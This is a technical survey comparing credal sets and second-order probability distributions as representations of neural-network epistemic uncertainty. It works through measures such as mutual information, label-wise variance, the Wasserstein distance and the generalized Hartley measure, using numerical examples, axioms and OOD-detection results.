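# Credal sets and probability distributions as representations of a neural network's epistemic uncertainty, compared on out-of-distribution detection and selective prediction

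## How a network yields a distribution or a credal set

A neural network classifier assigns an input to one of K classes. It computes one number per class and passes these numbers through the softmax function, which exponentiates them and rescales the results to sum to one. The output is a vector of class probabilities called the predictive distribution. With three classes, for example, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) gives them probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent. This vector describes how uncertain the outcome is, but not how reliable the probabilities themselves are. Researchers have two main ways of adding that information. They can place a probability distribution over the predictive distributions that might be right, or they can collect the plausible ones in a set, called a credal set, without weighting them.

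Researchers usually test both representations on selective prediction and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. In selective prediction, a model abstains on the inputs it is most uncertain about, and the evaluator measures its accuracy on the rest. In OOD detection, an uncertainty score has to separate inputs that resemble the training data from inputs that do not, such as a picture of a house number given to a network trained on animals and vehicles.

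### What one softmax output leaves out

A forecaster who must give a single probability of heads will probably answer 0.5 both for a coin that has landed heads in half of ten thousand tosses and for a bent coin that nobody has tossed. The remaining uncertainty about the first coin is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from the randomness of the toss and more tosses will not reduce it. The bent coin's tosses are random too, but the forecaster also does not know its chance of heads. This additional uncertainty is epistemic, and a few hundred tosses would remove most of it.

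Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, make the same comparison with a calculation. Let α be the coin's chance of heads. The average of α is 1/2 if every value between 0 and 1 is equally probable, and it is also 1/2 if α is known to be exactly 1/2. The average therefore does not distinguish ignorance of the coin's bias from knowledge that the coin is fair. A softmax output of (0.5, 0.5) has the same defect, because a softmax over K classes has only K − 1 free numbers and all of them describe the outcome.

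Standard training searches for one setting of the parameters that makes the training labels highly probable. Other settings might have fitted those labels nearly as well and given different answers on new inputs, but the trained network contains no information about them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that a standard network captures aleatoric but not epistemic uncertainty.

This is most harmful far from the training data. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, object to the common practice of reading softmax outputs as the model's confidence, and sketch a two-class problem in which a point far outside the data receives probability 1. As an invented example, suppose that the difference between the two class scores grows linearly as the input moves away from the data and reaches 10 at some remote point. The softmax then gives the first class a probability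 of 0.99995. Suppose that two other lines fit the training data equally well but reach 1 and −8 at the same point, which correspond to probabilities of 0.73 and 0.0003. Averaging the three probabilities gives 0.58 instead of the first line's near-certainty, and their spread shows that the training data barely constrain the prediction there. Confident failures also occur on ordinary photographs. For example, Hüllermeier and Waegeman show an ImageNet image that the classifier EfficientNet labelled "stone wall" with a probability of 87.63 per cent.

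The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than in the coin example. Two classes may overlap when only one feature is measured, which makes the uncertainty in the overlap look irreducible, but adding a second feature may separate them completely. Hüllermeier and Waegeman therefore treat the distinction as relative to a fixed learning problem, with its inputs, classes and candidate models. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) likewise argues, from a statistician's standpoint, that reducibility depends heavily on what counts as knowledge.

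For neural networks, epistemic uncertainty usually has a still narrower meaning, uncertainty about the trained parameters, as *Machine Learning* (2025) also observes. This definition leaves out the possibility that the whole family of models is wrong, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider a small omission for networks flexible enough to approximate almost any function. It also assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the training data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman warn that when they may not, even assessing the uncertainty becomes difficult. OOD detection breaks this assumption, so a good score is evidence that parameter uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs, though no theorem about the posterior guarantees that it will.

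### From a posterior to a handful of predictions

A Bayesian neural network keeps the alternatives that ordinary training throws away. Write θ for the parameters and D for the training data. Before training, the modeller chooses a prior p(θ), and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The likelihood p(D | θ) is large for parameters that make the training labels probable, so the posterior concentrates on parameters that fit the data and are not too improbable under the prior. Each θ yields one predictive distribution for a new input x, so the posterior over parameters induces a distribution over predictive distributions, the second-order distribution. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, emphasise that this distribution is specific to the input. The same posterior can give tightly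 clustered predictions for one photograph and widely scattered ones for the next.

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network of practical size, because such a network has too many parameters and computes a function that does not lend itself to exact integration (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015, *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*). Practical methods replace the posterior with something simpler.

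**Variational inference** looks for the closest match to the posterior within a family of manageable distributions. In the version of Blundell and colleagues, every weight has its own Gaussian, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Training adjusts these numbers to minimise the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, between the approximation q and the posterior. The posterior itself is unknown, but up to a constant the divergence equals an expression that does not contain it:

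KL(q ‖ prior) − E_q[log p(D | θ)]

The first term penalises departure from the prior, and the second rewards weights that fit the labels. At each training step the algorithm draws random noise ε from a standard Gaussian, sets each weight to μ + σε, computes the loss and passes the gradients back to μ and σ. The network needs only twice the usual number of parameters. After training, each new draw of noise gives a new set of weights and therefore another prediction. Because the chosen family gives each weight a separate Gaussian, q treats the weights as independent and cannot represent a posterior in which two weights are each uncertain but strongly correlated.

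**Monte Carlo dropout** draws its samples using dropout, which many networks already use to prevent overfitting. Dropout sets a random selection of units to zero at each training step and is normally switched off after training. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout before every weight layer in effect minimises the KL divergence between an approximate distribution and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model of functions. The approximate distribution is over weight matrices with randomly zeroed columns. To sample from it, the user leaves dropout on at prediction time and runs the same input through the network several times. Each pass drops different units and returns a different predictive distribution. The model does not change, and the passes can run in parallel. Gal and Ghahramani expect the resulting predictive distribution to have many modes, and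 they caution that its mean and variance "only give a glimpse" of it.

**Deep ensembles** do not use an explicit posterior. The user trains several networks of the same design from different random seeds and collects their predictions. Training ends at different parameters each time, so the networks tend to agree where the data constrain them and can differ elsewhere. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed the method in 2017 as a simple alternative to Bayesian neural networks. It is easy to implement and needs little tuning, but training and running five networks takes five times as much computation as one.

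Researchers disagree about whether a deep ensemble counts as Bayesian. In *probly*, a paper that presents a software package for uncertainty methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) call deep ensembles "non-Bayesian in spirit" but note that researchers typically interpret their members as samples from a posterior. The distinction matters when the members are weighted equally. Draws from a true posterior land more often on more probable parameters, so weighting each draw equally reproduces the posterior's weighting. Training from random seeds doesn't guarantee this. If three of five seeds end in similar solutions, the ensemble gives those solutions 60 per cent of the weight, whatever a posterior would have given them.

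Three cheaper variants fit the members into a single model, and Wang and colleagues describe how each does it:

- Batch ensembles split every weight matrix into a part that all members share and a small member-specific part of rank one, meaning that two vectors suffice to describe it. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 entries, four separate networks need four million numbers. A batch ensemble of four needs the shared million and 2,000 more for each member.
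- Masked ensembles give each member a binary mask that switches off certain units. In contrast to dropout the masks stay fixed, and their design controls how strongly the members correlate.
- Packed ensembles use grouped convolutions, which split a layer's channels into blocks that do not mix, so that several small members run side by side within one backbone.

Sharing saves computation but makes the ensemble members less independent. Wang and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that the variants' uncertainty estimates are comparable to those of full ensembles.

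By whichever route, the user ends up with M predictive distributions p₁, …, p_M for each input. M is usually small. Wang and colleagues follow common practice with five networks for a deep ensemble, use the default of four members for the cheaper variants, and run ten passes for variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout. The average of the M vectors serves as the prediction, and the class with the highest average probability is the one the model reports. In practice, then, "the second-order distribution" means equal weight on each of M points. A posterior over millions of parameters has shrunk to between four and ten probability vectors, and later steps make no use of where they came from. (Some networks skip the sampling and output the parameters of a smooth second-order distribution in a single pass, most often a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities.)

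### From the same predictions to a credal set

Credal sets come from the theory of imprecise probabilities, which uses a set of distributions when there is too little knowledge to single one out. Hofman and colleagues define a credal set as a closed convex set of probability distributions, meaning that it includes its boundary and every weighted average of any two of its members. In the original Bayesian use, an analyst who cannot justify a single prior starts from a set of priors, updates each on the data and obtains a set of posteriors. Some neural networks use this procedure, and others learn to output credal sets through specialized training, but the usual method takes little computation and starts from the M predictions that a Bayesian network or an ensemble already provides.

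A credal set gives each event, meaning any group of classes, a range of probabilities instead of one value. The lower probability of an event A is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set assigns to it, and the upper probability is the largest. The upper probability of A equals one minus the lower probability of the classes outside A. If the set contains only one distribution, both bounds equal the ordinary probability of A.

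With three classes, every predictive distribution can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one class and whose centre is the uniform distribution. Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, use this triangle to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is higher when the credal set is larger, and aleatoric uncertainty is higher when the set lies closer to the centre. A credal set can range from a single point, which represents full knowledge of the class probabilities, to the whole triangle, which represents complete ignorance.

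There are two standard ways to get from M points to such a region. The **convex hull** consists of all weighted averages of the M predictions and is the smallest convex set that contains them. With three predictions it is, in general, a triangle. The **interval credal set** starts from each class separately. For class k, let L_k be the lowest and U_k the highest probability among the M predictions. The set then contains every probability vector p with

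L_k ≤ p_k ≤ U_k for every class k.

Suppose that three networks look at a blurred photograph and return the following predictions.

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Network B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Network C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Interval | [0.5, 0.7] | [0.1, 0.4] | [0.1, 0.3] |

The vector (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) lies within all three intervals and sums to one, so it belongs to the interval credal set. However, it is outside the hull. Any average of the three predictions that puts weight on network A or C has a cat probability above 0.5, so only network B's own prediction gives exactly 0.5 for cat, and it gives 0.4 for dog and 0.1 for fox. The vector combines B's low probability for cat with C's high probability for fox.

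The same happens at (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). These two vectors and the three predictions are the corners of the interval set, a pentagon with 1.75 times the area of the hull. The intervals record the range of each class but not how the classes vary together. Here they omit the fact that, in the prediction with the lowest cat probability, the difference goes entirely to dog and the fox probability is unchanged.

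How much this matters depends on the number of classes. With two classes, the hull and the interval set are the same, since both contain every distribution whose first-class probability lies between the lowest and highest predicted. With three classes, the sets can differ, as above, but they give the same lower and upper probability to every event. This is because every nontrivial event is either one class or all classes but one, so the lowest and highest probabilities of each class fix its range. For example, the probability of "dog or fox" ranges from 0.3 to 0.5 in both sets. With four or more classes, the bounds can also differ. For example, the predictions (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4) both give the first two classes a total probability of 0.5, so every distribution in their hull does too. The interval set allows 0.1 to 0.4 for each class, so it contains (0.1, 0.1, 0.4,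 0.4), and the total probability of the first two classes ranges from 0.2 to 0.8.

The interval construction is convenient because it needs only two numbers per class, however large M is, and an optimiser can search the set for an extreme value using simple bounds. Wang and colleagues chose it for their comparison because they considered it common and computationally efficient. Hofman and colleagues' survey of credal methods lists both the hull of ensemble predictions and class-wise intervals as established options. A result for "the credal set of an ensemble" can therefore refer to either region, and with ten or more classes the interval set may be much looser than the hull.

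### Weights over candidates, or a list of candidates

The representations now start from the same M vectors but differ in what they imply about them. For the blurred photograph, the second-order distribution assigns equal probability to the predictions of networks A, B and C and zero probability to every other vector, including (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which is halfway between A and B. This is odd if taken literally, but users accept it because they cannot compute the smoother distribution that the three points stand in for.

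Reporting a credal set means claiming only that the class probabilities lie somewhere in the region. The set includes the halfway vector, the three predictions and every other point up to the boundary. It does not assign relative likelihoods to these points, so it gives no basis for calling the centre of the region more likely than its edge.

Adding a fourth network shows the difference. If it repeats A's prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the second-order distribution puts half its weight on that prediction, and the average moves from (0.60, 0.23, 0.17) to about (0.63, 0.23, 0.15), but the hull and the intervals don't change. If the fourth network instead predicts (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the average moves to about (0.48, 0.20, 0.33), and the intervals widen to [0.1, 0.7] for cat and [0.1, 0.8] for fox. If a hundred more networks then agree with the first three, the fourth network's weight falls below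 one per cent, but the intervals don't narrow.

A credal set built this way can therefore only grow as M increases, whereas the average over posterior draws converges as more are added. The size of a set from ten dropout passes is thus not directly comparable to that of a set from four ensemble members, even if the networks are equally good. One badly trained network can enlarge the set needlessly, but on an unfamiliar input, a single network that disagrees with the rest may be the only sign that the data did not determine the answer.

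Hüllermeier and Waegeman trace the contrast between distributions and sets to the requirement that probabilities sum to one, which means that making one candidate more probable takes probability from the others. Adding a candidate to a set doesn't affect whether the others belong to it.

Both representations capture epistemic uncertainty only when the M networks disagree. If all M networks return the same wrong vector, the second-order distribution has no spread, both credal sets shrink to a point, and the measured epistemic uncertainty is zero. Taking minima and maxima also doesn't ensure that the true class probabilities fall inside the region. Javanmardi and colleagues obtain a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability on average over inputs, but they need a separate calibration set in which each example has a distribution over labels, for instance from the votes of several annotators.

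The M predictions also cannot be recovered from the hull or the intervals computed from them. The intervals alone do not show how many networks there were, which of them agreed, or where between the bounds most of them lay. Because the credal set is computed from the predictions, it contains no evidence about the input that they lack. If it still does better on abstention or OOD detection, the gain must come from discarding some of the information in the predictions and from the measure that turns the credal set into a score.

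## Measures of epistemic uncertainty for distributions and for credal sets

To refer the most uncertain photographs to an expert, a user needs a score for each photograph that rises with epistemic uncertainty. Wang and colleagues use six such measures in their comparison, three for each representation, all computed from the same M predictions. Abstention and OOD detection depend only on how a measure ranks the inputs, so two measures that always produce the same ranking are interchangeable for these tasks, even if their units differ. The six measures below, however, can rank the same inputs differently.

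### Scoring a distribution by its spread

**Mutual information (MI)** is the most common choice. It builds on Shannon entropy, which is 0 bits for a certain prediction and log₂ K for a uniform one:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

Let p̄ be the average of the M predictions. Then

MI = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)

The entropy of the average prediction p̄ represents total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members represents aleatoric uncertainty, because H(p_m) is the uncertainty about the class that would remain if p_m were the true distribution. The difference between the two, MI, represents epistemic uncertainty and equals the average KL divergence of the members from p̄. For the blurred photograph in the previous section, the three networks gave cat, dog and fox the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The entropy of their average is 1.363 bits and their average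 entropy is 1.271 bits, so MI is 0.092 bits.

**Label-wise variance (LWV)** treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, take the variance of each class probability across the members and add the results:

LWV = Σ_k (1/M) Σ_m (p_m,k − p̄_k)²

The photograph's epistemic uncertainty is 0.0067 for cat, 0.0156 for dog and 0.0089 for fox, or 0.031 in total, so half of the disagreement is about the dog class. This breakdown is useful when mistakes on some classes matter more than mistakes on others. On one tumour scan, an ensemble had negligible epistemic uncertainty about melanoma but a lot about lung cancer and lymphoma, so a doctor could label more examples of only those two classes.

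**The Wasserstein distance measure (WD)** comes from optimal transport, the theory of moving probability from one place to another at the lowest cost. Sale, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, start from the cases without epistemic uncertainty, in which all the weight lies on a single prediction q. They then measure how far the actual second-order distribution is from the nearest such case. The distance between two predictions is half the sum of their absolute differences, known as the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that must change class to turn one into the other. Every member has to travel to the same q, so the formula is

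WD = min_q Σ_m ½ Σ_k |p_m,k − q_k|

With two classes, the best q is the median of the members. With more classes, the medians need not sum to one. For the photograph, they are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, which sum to 0.9, so the user has to solve a small optimisation problem to find q. One solution is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which lies at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 from the three networks and gives a WD of 0.4.

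This version, from Wang and colleagues, sums the distances. The original definition averages them, which would give 0.13. Dividing by M doesn't change how inputs rank within one ensemble, but the sum gives ten dropout passes twice the score of five networks with the same average distance.

### Scoring a credal set by its extremes

**The entropy difference (Hdiff)** applies Shannon entropy to every distribution in the credal set C and reports the width of the resulting range:

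Hdiff = max_{p∈C} H(p) − min_{p∈C} H(p)

The lowest entropy in a credal set is the least aleatoric uncertainty there can be if one of the set's distributions is right. The highest entropy serves as total uncertainty. In the photograph's interval credal set, the highest entropy is 1.5 bits, at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and the lowest is 1.157 bits, at network A's prediction, so Hdiff, the difference between them, is 0.343 bits. The hull has the same lowest entropy but excludes (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), so its highest entropy is 1.440 bits and its Hdiff is 0.283 bits.

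**The generalized Hartley measure (GH)** extends the Hartley measure from plain sets to credal sets. If someone knows only that the answer is one of n alternatives, the Hartley measure of their uncertainty is log₂ n. A credal set usually gives more information than that, so GH divides the probability among sets of classes and averages their Hartley measures, weighted by those probabilities.

The first step is to find the lower probability of every set of classes A. For an interval credal set it is

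ν(A) = max( Σ_{k∈A} L_k , 1 − Σ_{k∉A} U_k )

The classes in A receive at least the sum of their own lower bounds. They also receive at least whatever the other classes cannot take up at their upper bounds. The second step finds the mass m(A), the part of ν(A) that does not already belong to smaller sets inside A:

m(A) = Σ_{B⊆A} (−1)^|A∖B| ν(B)

The alternating signs correct for sets that the sum would otherwise count more than once. Finally,

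GH = Σ_A m(A) log₂ |A|

where |A| is the number of classes in A. The photograph gives the following values.

| Set of classes | Lower probability | Mass | log₂ of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dog | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Fox | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cat or dog | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Cat or fox | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog or fox | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 0.1 | 1.585 |

Single classes hold 0.7 of the mass and contribute nothing, because a set of one class contains no alternatives. The remaining 0.3 gives a GH of 0.358. Some masses can be negative, so reading them as shares of probability is only an aid to understanding. For example, if each of three classes has the probability interval [0, 0.5], each pair has a mass of 0.5 and the full set has a mass of −0.5.

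**Maximum mean imprecision (MMI)** is the newest of the six. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, start from a family of distances that compare two distributions by the expectations they give to a set of test functions and report the largest gap. They extend these distances to lower and upper probabilities by replacing the ordinary expectation with the Choquet integral. For an interval credal set, the Choquet integral with respect to the lower probability is the lowest expectation that any distribution in the set gives. Measuring the distance between a credal set's lower probability and its own upper probability then gives a score for the set's imprecision. Wang and colleagues use the version based on total variation, in which the test functions reduce to events:

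MMI = max_A [upper probability of A − lower probability of A]

For the photograph, the gap is 0.2 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.2 for fox. A pair of classes has the same gap as the class it leaves out, so MMI, the largest gap, is 0.3. This is also the largest total variation distance between any two distributions in the credal set, which here is the distance between networks B and C. GH and MMI depend only on the credal set's lower and upper probabilities. With three classes, the hull and the interval set have the same lower and upper probabilities, so GH and MMI are the same for both sets, unlike Hdiff.

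### Two ensembles with the same range

Two ensembles of five networks show the effect of dropping the weights. There are two classes, and the numbers are the probabilities of the first class.

- The clustered ensemble predicts 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8.
- The split ensemble predicts 0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8.

Both average 0.5, and both give the credal set [0.2, 0.8].

| Measure | Clustered | Split |
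|---|---|---|
| MI | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| LWV | 0.072 | 0.144 |
| WD (sum) | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Hdiff | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| GH | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| MMI | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The distribution measures double because four networks are now 0.3 away from the centre instead of two. The credal measures cannot change because their input is the same in both cases. The highest entropy in [0.2, 0.8] is 1 bit, at 0.5, and the lowest is 0.722 bits, at either end. For GH, an interval [a, b] puts a mass of a on the first class, 1 − b on the second and b − a on the pair. With two classes, GH is therefore b − a, the range of the predictions, and so is MMI.

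The split ensemble should get a higher score if its members are draws from a posterior, because it is then evidence that much of the posterior lies far from the centre. If the members come only from a rough search for predictions that the data allow, the additional networks at 0.2 and 0.8 add no new predictions and give no reason for a higher score.

With two classes, WD is closely related to the credal measures GH and MMI. If we pair the lowest prediction with the highest, the second lowest with the second highest, and so on, the median lies between the two members of every pair. Their distances to the median therefore add up to the gap between them, and WD is the sum of these gaps. The gaps are 0.6 and 0 in the clustered ensemble, and 0.6 and 0.6 in the split one. GH and MMI use only the outermost gap, which is the range of the predictions. With two or three networks there is only one gap,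 so WD, GH and MMI are equal. With four or five networks, WD adds a single inner gap. These three measures can therefore be expected to rank inputs similarly on two-class tasks with small ensembles, although WD is a measure for distributions and GH and MMI are measures for credal sets. MI and Hdiff have no comparable relationship, because MI averages entropy and Hdiff uses its extremes.

### Where the entropy difference misleads

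Entropy changes quickly when a probability is near 0 or 1 and slowly when it is near 0.5, so Hdiff can differ greatly between intervals of equal width.

| Interval | Width (GH and MMI) | Hdiff |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.1] | 0.1 | 0.469 |
| [0.45, 0.55] | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| [0, 0.5] | 0.5 | 1 |
| [0, 1] | 1 | 1 |

Every distribution in the interval [0, 0.1] strongly favours the second class, so the predicted class is not in doubt, whereas the distributions in [0.45, 0.55] disagree about which class is more probable. A model that abstained on the highest Hdiff would still reject the [0, 0.1] case first. Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker (2022) make this objection in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning* and consider the behaviour the opposite of what classification requires.

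The last two rows of the table show a separate problem. Hdiff reaches its maximum once the set contains both a certain prediction and the uniform one, so a learner that has excluded every probability above 0.5 gets the same score as one that has excluded nothing. The same happens with more classes. Wang and colleagues note that with three classes, any credal set that contains the centre of the triangle and one corner has the same Hdiff. A line from the centre to a corner therefore has the same Hdiff as the whole triangle.

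Hdiff is a coherent measure of how uncertain a learner is about the amount of randomness in the outcome. Hüllermeier and colleagues point out that it refers to the size of the set of candidate entropies, whereas GH refers to the size of the set of candidate probabilities. Someone who wants to know whether a process is noisy or deterministic may find [0, 0.5] as uninformative as [0, 1], since both allow every entropy from 0 to 1 bit. Hdiff causes problems when researchers use it to decide which predictions to trust.

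Hüllermeier and colleagues tested this on two-class problems. They trained random forests of 100 decision trees on nine data sets from the UCI repository, using 70 per cent of the data for training and repeating the experiment 100 times. They turned the trees' predictions into intervals, let the model abstain on the test cases that each measure rated most uncertain, and plotted the accuracy on the rest. The range of the predictions gave good curves. Hdiff was visibly worse, and so was upper entropy minus GH, an established measure of aleatoric uncertainty. They conclude that the measures with better theoretical properties also work better in practice. They report no significance tests for the curves, and forests produce much less extreme probabilities than neural networks do, but the failure is what we would expect from the table above.

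They also propose a measure of total uncertainty for two classes, min(1 − a, b), which is the sum of an aleatoric part, min(a, 1 − b), and the range b − a. For [0.2, 0.8], the total of 0.8 consists of 0.2 and 0.6. The intervals [0.45, 0.55] and [0, 0.1] have the same range, but their totals are 0.55 and 0.1. Hüllermeier and colleagues left the extension to more classes for future work. In *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Chau and colleagues (2026) propose distance-based measures for more classes that reproduce established ones for two. They report favourable results with little computation.

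### Which measures satisfy which axioms

Researchers have tried to settle such disputes by listing properties, called axioms, that any sound measure should have. For second-order distributions the debate starts with Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They require a measure of epistemic uncertainty to be non-negative and to vanish when all the weight lies on one prediction. They add three further requirements:

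- **Ignorance.** The measure is largest for the uniform second-order distribution, which spreads its weight evenly over all possible predictions.
- **Spread.** The measure rises, or at least does not fall, when the predictions move apart without changing their average.
- **Shift.** The measure stays the same when all predictions move by the same amount.

Wimmer and colleagues claim that MI violates all three. Their objection about shifts is correct. Two networks that predict 0.4 and 0.6 have an MI of 0.029, and two that predict 0.8 and 1.0 have an MI of 0.108, although the predictions in each pair are equally far apart. Their example shows a smaller difference than they report. For uniform distributions on [0.3, 0.7] and [0.45, 0.85], they give values of 0.04 and 0.08, but integrating the formula gives 0.039 and 0.043.

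An advocate of MI could reply that the location should matter. Lowering a rare event's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes it a hundred times rarer, which is a large change for a user who has to price that event. Hüllermeier and colleagues accept that this sensitivity can make sense in information theory, where rare events are critical, but not for choosing the most probable class.

The claim about spread does not hold. Entropy is concave, so moving predictions apart without changing their average lowers their average entropy but not the entropy of the average. MI is the difference between the two, so it must rise, as in the doubling from the clustered to the split ensemble. Wimmer and colleagues' counterexample is not a mean-preserving spread, because it moves from an even mix of 0.45 and 0.95, with a mean of 0.7, to a uniform distribution on [0, 1], with a mean of 0.5. In their later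 label-wise paper, Sale and colleagues, including Wimmer, prove that entropy measures computed class by class satisfy the strict form of the spread axiom.

Researchers disagree about the ignorance axiom. With two classes, the uniform second-order distribution has an MI of 0.28 bits, while an even mix of "certainly the first class" and "certainly the second class" has the maximum, 1 bit. Wimmer and colleagues object that a learner that believes in the mix at least knows that the outcome is not random, and they conclude that MI measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. In their distance-based paper, Sale and colleagues argue instead that if every candidate is a certain prediction, all the uncertainty is epistemic and should be greatest when the candidates are equally weighted. They rewrite the axiom accordingly. LWV and WD are also higher for the mix than for the uniform distribution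 (0.5 against 0.167 for LWV, and 0.5 against 0.25 for WD), so none of the three distribution measures satisfies the original axiom.

This dispute cannot arise with credal sets, because every prediction between 0 and 1 is a weighted average of the two certain ones, so the credal set built from the mix is the whole interval. A learner split between the two certain predictions and a learner with no knowledge therefore have the same credal set, and every credal measure gives them the same score. Advocates of credal sets can see this as suitable caution, while critics can see it as a loss of the information that Wimmer and colleagues wanted a measure to use.

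The table below applies these requirements to all six measures, with the credal measures computed from the same predictions.

| Requirement | MI | LWV | WD | Hdiff | GH | MMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero when all members agree | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Response to a mean-preserving spread | Rises | Rises | Rises or stays level | Rises or stays level | Rises or stays level | Rises or stays level |
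| Unchanged by a common shift | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Complete ignorance against an even mix of certainties | Lower | Lower | Lower | Equal | Equal | Equal |

The label-wise paper proves the entries for LWV, and the distance-based paper proves that WD meets that paper's requirements for epistemic uncertainty. The credal entries follow from the definitions. Moving predictions apart around the same average can only widen the hull and the intervals, and shifting all predictions by the same amount moves the lower and upper probability of each event equally.

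A score that is allowed to stay level can miss real changes. Suppose the two networks at 0.8 in the split ensemble move to 0.7 and 0.9. MI rises from 0.222 to 0.241 and LWV from 0.144 to 0.152. The range grows to 0.7, and GH and MMI grow with it. WD stays at 1.2 because one network moves towards the median by as much as the other moves away.

Schweighofer and colleagues (2023) propose an alternative to MI that averages the KL divergence between pairs of members instead of between each member and the members' average prediction. Sale and colleagues object in the distance-based paper that this score has no upper limit. It becomes infinite if one network gives zero probability to a class and another gives it a positive probability.

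Older axioms for credal sets, which Hüllermeier and colleagues review, concern total uncertainty. They require a measure to be continuous, to stay between fixed limits, never to fall when the set grows, to equal Shannon entropy when the set contains a single distribution, and to be additive over two independent questions. By design, GH violates the Shannon entropy requirement, because it is zero whenever the distribution is known, however random the outcome. Hüllermeier and colleagues regard this as right for an epistemic measure, and they doubt that additivity matters much in machine learning. GH never falls when the credal set grows, because a larger set can never raise the lower probabilities, and each of these except that of the full set of classes has a negative total weight in the formula for GH.

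Chau and colleagues report that MMI satisfies several basic axioms from this literature. Some are easy to confirm from the formula: MMI lies between 0 and 1, is 0 for a single distribution and never falls when the set grows. However, MMI reaches its maximum once a single event is completely undetermined, so beyond that point it cannot separate two-way from ten-way confusion. Suppose a learner has narrowed ten classes down to cat and dog but has no further information. The probability of cat ranges from 0 to 1, so MMI is already 1, the same as if all ten classes were open. GH is 1 bit in the narrowed case and 3.32 bits in the open one. None of the axioms discussed here rules out this limitation of MMI.

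Experiments do not show that satisfying more axioms by itself improves results. In the label-wise paper, Sale and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks and compared MI with LWV on OOD detection. They report AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. For networks trained on pictures of clothing, MI reached 0.895 and LWV 0.882 on handwritten digits, and 0.969 and 0.959 on Japanese characters. For networks trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, MI reached 0.760 and LWV 0.761 on house numbers, with standard deviations over 0.02. LWV's invariance to shifts brought no visible gain in these tests. Sale and colleagues state that they aimed only to show that label-wise measures are competitive.

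Wimmer and colleagues' experiments are harder to interpret. They compared deep ensembles of ten networks with ten samples from a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the parameters of one trained network. When they enlarged the training set from 1 to 100 per cent of the data, the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty fell in three of four cases, although the randomness of the task was constant. When they shrank images to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed but MI mostly stayed low. When they showed polygons to networks trained on rectangles, nearly all the additional uncertainty was epistemic for the Laplace samples, but it was divided between both parts for the deep ensemble. Wimmer and colleagues read these results as evidence against the entropy measures. However, the ensemble and the Laplace samples gave different results under the same measure, which suggests that much of the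 trouble comes from the predictions. If ten networks agree on a blurred image, LWV, WD and the credal measures will be low too.

### Measures derived from scoring rules

The axioms take a measure as given and check its properties. Another approach starts from the cost of a wrong forecast. A scoring rule assigns a loss to a predicted probability once the outcome is known, and it is proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected loss. In the label-wise paper, Sale and colleagues define the three kinds of uncertainty with such a rule:

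- Total uncertainty is the lowest expected loss that a forecaster can achieve knowing only the second-order distribution.
- Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss of a forecaster who learns the true probabilities before predicting.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the difference, the expected loss that this knowledge would save.

Under a proper scoring rule, the best forecast without further knowledge is the average p̄. MI and LWV both measure how much the expected loss would fall if the correct distribution were known. MI uses the logarithmic loss on the whole probability vector, and LWV uses squared error summed over the classes. MI is sensitive to changes in probabilities near 0 and 1 because the logarithmic loss for confident errors has no upper limit.

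This derivation also answers Wimmer and colleagues' objection to adding aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They argue that a completely ignorant learner should have maximal total uncertainty and maximal epistemic uncertainty. On a common scale, this would leave zero aleatoric uncertainty, even though the learner has no reason to think the outcome is certain. In the loss-based account, the aleatoric part is an average over what the learner believes, not an estimate of the true randomness, so the sum is correct by construction. Their objection is still a useful warning about interpretation, since the average is only as good as the beliefs behind it.

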